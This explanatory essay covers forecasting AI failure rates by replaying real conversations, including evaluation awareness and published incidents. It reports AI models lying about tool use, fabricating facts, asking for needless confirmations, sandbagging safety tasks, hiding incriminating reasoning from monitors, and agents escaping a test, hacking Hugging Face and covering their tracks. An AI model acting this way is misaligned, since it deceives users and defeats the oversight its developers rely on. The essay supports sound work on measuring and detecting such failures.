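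A firm that uses a fixed prompt also has to test again whenever someone edits it. It can do this fairly cheaply by running the old and new prompts on the same messages. Suppose Firm 2 tries both on 500 messages, and failures rise from 35 to 50. If these were two separate samples, the increase could easily be chance. But if 20 messages that used to succeed now fail, and only 5 that used to fail now succeed, the evidence is much stronger. With two equally good prompts, about as many messages should change in one direction as in the other, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time.

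## Evidence from deployed systems: whether tests predict failure rates in use

A firm that tries two prompts on the same 500 messages learns which one works better on those messages, but not how often the model will fail on next month's messages. To check whether a test can predict this failure rate, someone has to use the test to forecast it, wait until people have used the model, and count the failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of OpenAI doing this with ChatGPT.

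### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. It takes a random sample of the messages that users sent to GPT-5.2, along with the conversation before each one. It deletes GPT-5.2's reply and everything after it, and GPT-5.4 writes a new reply. An automated search looks for new kinds of failure, and a separate model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each reply for the known kinds. If 20 of 100,000 replies contain harassment, the forecast rate is 20 per 100,000. After the release, the same grader judges a sample of GPT-5.4's replies to users.

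This is the weighted sum from the two-firm example, with each sampled conversation treated as its own kind of case. A random sample already contains routine and hard conversations in about the right proportions, so nobody has to sort them or estimate the share of each.

The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover content that ChatGPT shouldn't produce, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from between August 2025 and March 2026. All the users had let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, coding agents and companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models, so it would not include a billing service like Firm 1's.

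For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts before they looked at the outcomes. They filed a first version on 6 March 2026, before the release, and a revised one on 20 April, after making the simulation more realistic. The forecasts for earlier models are retrospective.

### How close the forecasts came

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
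|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lies about tools became three times as common with GPT-5.4, and the forecast was only 4% too low. The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as the simulation predicted. Williams and colleagues say that errors this large currently limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

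Most forecasts were much closer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, so with an error of that size a true rate of 10 would be predicted as 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some failures are common in every model and others are rare in all of them. Calculated from the rates the paper publishes for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts instead would have given 0.87.

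One registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat this simple forecast, but the results didn't support it. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The scoring rule gives more weight to common failures, and the simulation's poor predictions for fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its good prediction for lies about tools.

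The simulation did better in categories where the failure rate had changed more. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was closer than the old rate in eight of them. It was closer in three of the other nine. This comparison favours the simulation, because the old rate is by definition off by at least that factor in the first group. Nobody knows before a release which categories will be in that group. Still, developers mostly want a warning about large changes, which the old rates can't give.

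The researchers also checked whether the simulation could predict if a failure would become more or less common. They compared it with *challenging prompts*, one of OpenAI's regular safety tests, which uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7, which is about chance. With smaller changes included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

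Williams and colleagues tried to convert failure rates on challenging prompts into failure rates in use as well. For each category, they fitted a line through the results of three earlier models, with both rates on logarithmic scales. In effect, they were looking for an acceleration factor for hard prompts. The figures for hateful content show why this is difficult:

| Model | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures in use, per 100,000 replies |
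|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 |

GPT-5.4 failed on half as many challenging prompts as GPT-5 but produced hateful content more than three times as often in use. A buyer who relied on the stress-test results would have chosen the model that produced more hateful content. The simulation's estimates were closer to the actual rates than the converted ones in six of nine categories. The researchers don't present this comparison as a confirmed result because they corrected an error in the converted estimates after seeing the outcomes, though the correction made their own method look worse.

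The same grader produced both the forecasts and the outcomes. If it misses about half of all fabricated facts both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too low. Good agreement therefore means that a developer can predict its grader's results, but the grader's accuracy needs a separate check.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast for GPT-5.4 can be wrong because its users hold different conversations from GPT-5.2's users, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the real product, even on identical conversations. To separate these two causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own deployment.

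Suppose the original forecast is 10 failures per 100,000 replies, the second simulation gives 15, and the real rate is 60. The first two numbers differ only in the conversations used, so the change in conversations accounts for an error of 1.5 times. The last two differ only in the environment, which accounts for an error of 4 times. Together, these errors make the real rate six times the forecast. The two errors can also cancel. If the real rate were 10, the forecast would match it even though each part was off by a factor of 1.5.

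In the actual results, the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking, came from differences between the simulated environment and real use. With a perfectly realistic environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search may return different results a month later and the model's reply may depend on them.

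The error from changed conversations was small, so continuing from another model's replies seems to have done little harm here, at least for failures that a grader can see in a single reply. This partly resolves the earlier worry about fixed histories. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

Failure rates also changed while the model stayed the same. The median week-to-week variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, though the reverse was true for the categories with the largest changes. A firm that measures its failure rate at launch therefore can't assume the figure will still be right two months later, even if it keeps the same model.

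However, users' behaviour may not explain all of this variation. Williams and colleagues point out that OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during the deployments. Chance must also contribute. The researchers had about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 from just over seven weeks. A failure that occurs in 5 of 100,000 replies would appear in that sample only once or twice a week, so its weekly rate could easily double or fall to zero by chance.

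### Reusing the conversations and testing each model again

In deployment simulation, OpenAI samples one environment and reuses that operational profile to test each new model. A hardware engineer, by contrast, measures a chip once and applies the result in many environments.

The results give some support to one assumption behind the weighted sum. What people asked ChatGPT changed somewhat from one release to the next, but this alone never put a forecast for GPT-5.4 off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Another assumption looks weaker, because the same model on the same conversations sometimes failed at a very different rate when the software and tools around it changed. A firm makes this kind of change when it connects a model to its own billing system.

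The product was ChatGPT throughout the study, and its user base stayed largely the same. Firm 1 has different customers, documents and a different system prompt, and the forecasts for ChatGPT can't show how large an error these differences would cause together.

Firm 1 could use the method when it considers a new model. If it replayed 10,000 of its own conversations and the new model failed as often as the old one, it would see about 56 failures, enough for it to notice if the rate had doubled. A firm about to launch its first service has no such conversations to replay. It could start with letters its staff have answered, but customers may write differently to a machine.

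### Conversations from other users and other years

A developer could learn more about transfer by using one group of users' conversations to forecast failures among another group. Williams and colleagues did a version of this with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers got free access to the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let researchers publish their chats. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT.

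Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. An error of 2.44 would turn a true rate of 10 into a forecast of about 24 or 4. Predictions from WildChat of which of two models would do better in a category were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing, but a buyer would want more evidence before choosing a model.

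So the forecasts were only moderately worse when they used conversations from different users two or three years earlier. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring a model on one operational profile and applying the result to another. But WildChat's users were also chatting with a general assistant. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, add that both sets of rates came from the same system, including its safeguards, so they describe the deployed system rather than the model alone. The test therefore changed only the inputs, not the rest of the application.

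Sheahan and Carroll extended the comparison to five models. The correlation between failure rates in replayed WildChat conversations and those in real use was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat also revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to the real one. This failure first appeared with GPT-5.1, so old conversations can evidently bring out faults in a new model that the original chats can't have contained.

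Predictions were much worse for six agent-related categories, such as lying about tools and claiming to work in the background, where Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as elsewhere. The same post gives an average error of 3.6 times across all eight categories of misalignment, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure because six of those eight are the agent-related ones. The gap is probably real, since a test that allows for small counts also found it, but its size is uncertain. We would also expect a gap from the data, because about two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

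Tests predicted models' rankings more accurately than their failure rates. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for writing artificial conversations that provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models, although Petri used invented emergencies and temptations rather than everyday chats.

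This could mean that models differ in some general trait that shows up almost anywhere, which would support the idea of a general failure profile. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts or clumsy refusals. In that case, both tests measure everyday quality and provide little information about rare, serious failures. They don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI model may judge other OpenAI models too leniently. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was OpenAI's o3, which could share that bias.

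### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a chat requires only its text, but an agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files, websites and services that have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI addresses this by having another language model simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. They gave the simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to online services. They then showed a judge one real and one simulated continuation of a task and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids,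 and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Realistic text doesn't guarantee a realistic failure rate, so the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself. The rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones, and OpenAI describes the difference as just about within the margin of error. This suggests that developers can reduce the environment error that spoiled the forecast for calculator hacking, at least for coding tasks inside one company.

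OpenAI now uses the method before it releases models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. In the simulation, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even a perfect simulation can miss failures that are rare relative to its sample size. OpenAI puts the detection limit for its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. For failures this rare, developers still need stress tests and extrapolation.

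### When a model recognises a test

A language model may respond differently to a question if it can tell that the question is a test. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. It has no counterpart in hardware testing, since a memory cell reacts to a neutron in the same way whether the neutron comes from an accelerator or from a cosmic ray.

Suppose a model fails in 2% of runs when it believes the work is real and in 0.1% when it believes it is in a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, the tester will measure

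99% × 0.1% + 1% × 2% ≈ 0.12%

If it mistakes 5% of real work for a test, the failure rate in use will be

5% × 0.1% + 95% × 2% ≈ 1.9%

The real rate is about 16 times the measured one.

Williams and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test or real use. They also searched the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements that someone was testing its alignment. Finally, they looked for *metagaming*, OpenAI's term for reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task.

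| Source of the transcripts | Detector calls it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

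In every group of traditional tests, including two that the table leaves out, the detector recognised between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts as tests. It classified simulated conversations almost exactly as it did real ones. This strongly supports replaying real conversations, since the model has almost no cue that anything has changed.

The detector's near-perfect score overstates the problem in some tests. It often relied on obvious signs, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py, and the researchers had told it to look for tests. A model can recognise a mathematics competition and still solve the problem as it would for a student. The concern is greater for tests of behaviour. A monitor read GPT-5.2's reasoning and rated, from 0 to 100, how much metagaming had influenced GPT-5.2's decisions. The ratings averaged 73 in tests for reward hacking and 51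 in tests for scheming, but below 0.1 in real and simulated use. These ratings are one model's assessment of another's reasoning, so measuring the effect on failures directly would require running the same task with and without the cues.

Models' awareness that they are being tested appears to be growing. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to extracts quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two models performed about equally well on most alignment tests. If the newer model recognises more of the tests, equal scores could hide worse behaviour in use.

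Improvements are hard to interpret for the same reason. One of OpenAI's tests is a honeypot, which leaves a forbidden shortcut where the agent can find it. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. The failure rate therefore fell almost eightyfold, from 5.5% to 0.07%. The newer model may be that much better behaved, or it may be better at spotting a trap, and we can't tell which from the two percentages alone.

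A model that recognises a test might also do badly on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. The news site Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, the first author of the simulation study, as saying he is very worried that GPT-6 Astra is doing this on safety-related tasks it doesn't like.

Replaying real conversations removes most of the cues, but grading the categories of misalignment still depends on what the model writes in its chain of thought. For instance, a fact counts as fabricated if the model presents it as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and thezvi's extracts say that GPT-6.2 Astra is better still at evading monitors in some tests. If a model stops writing down that a claim is false, the measured rate of fabricated facts will drop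 in both the simulation and production, so the forecast will appear correct even though users receive as many false claims as before.

OpenAI added a warning to the GPT-6 Astra system card six days after publishing it. The card now says that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting, and that readers should consider the alignment results together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

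### What published incidents can prove

Some failures become public without anyone having forecast them or sampled for them. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test, hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, and tried to cover their tracks. Similar incidents happened at Anthropic. By October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, and that month Anthropic released a report on its own models' unintended actions.

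One such case is enough to prove that a failure can occur, however many clean tests came before it. It can also reveal a kind of failure that no tester had thought to look for. But a failure rate needs a number of runs to divide by, and lists of incidents don't supply one. The rate that 19 cases imply depends entirely on this missing number:

| If the 19 cases came from | The rate would be about |
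|---|---|
| 100,000 runs | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10 million runs | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 billion runs | 1 in 50 million |

The count of 19 is also uncertain, because a company can publish only the incidents it has noticed, and it decides which of those to publish. If it improves its monitoring, it may report more incidents in a year when its agents fail less often. A buyer who compares two developers by their published incidents might therefore penalize the one that reports more honestly.

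Conditions also change after an incident. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after the break-in at Hugging Face, so even an exact failure rate for July would not describe its agents in December. The study of misrepresentation in coding sessions is more useful to a firm because it counted the sessions as well as the failures.

A developer can still estimate a failure rate from an incident by recreating the situation and running the agent in it many times. If the agent misbehaves in 30 of 1,000 attempts, its failure rate in that situation is about 3%, provided it doesn't recognise the reconstruction as a test. A failure profile could include that figure, and each firm could weight it by how often its own agents encounter that situation.
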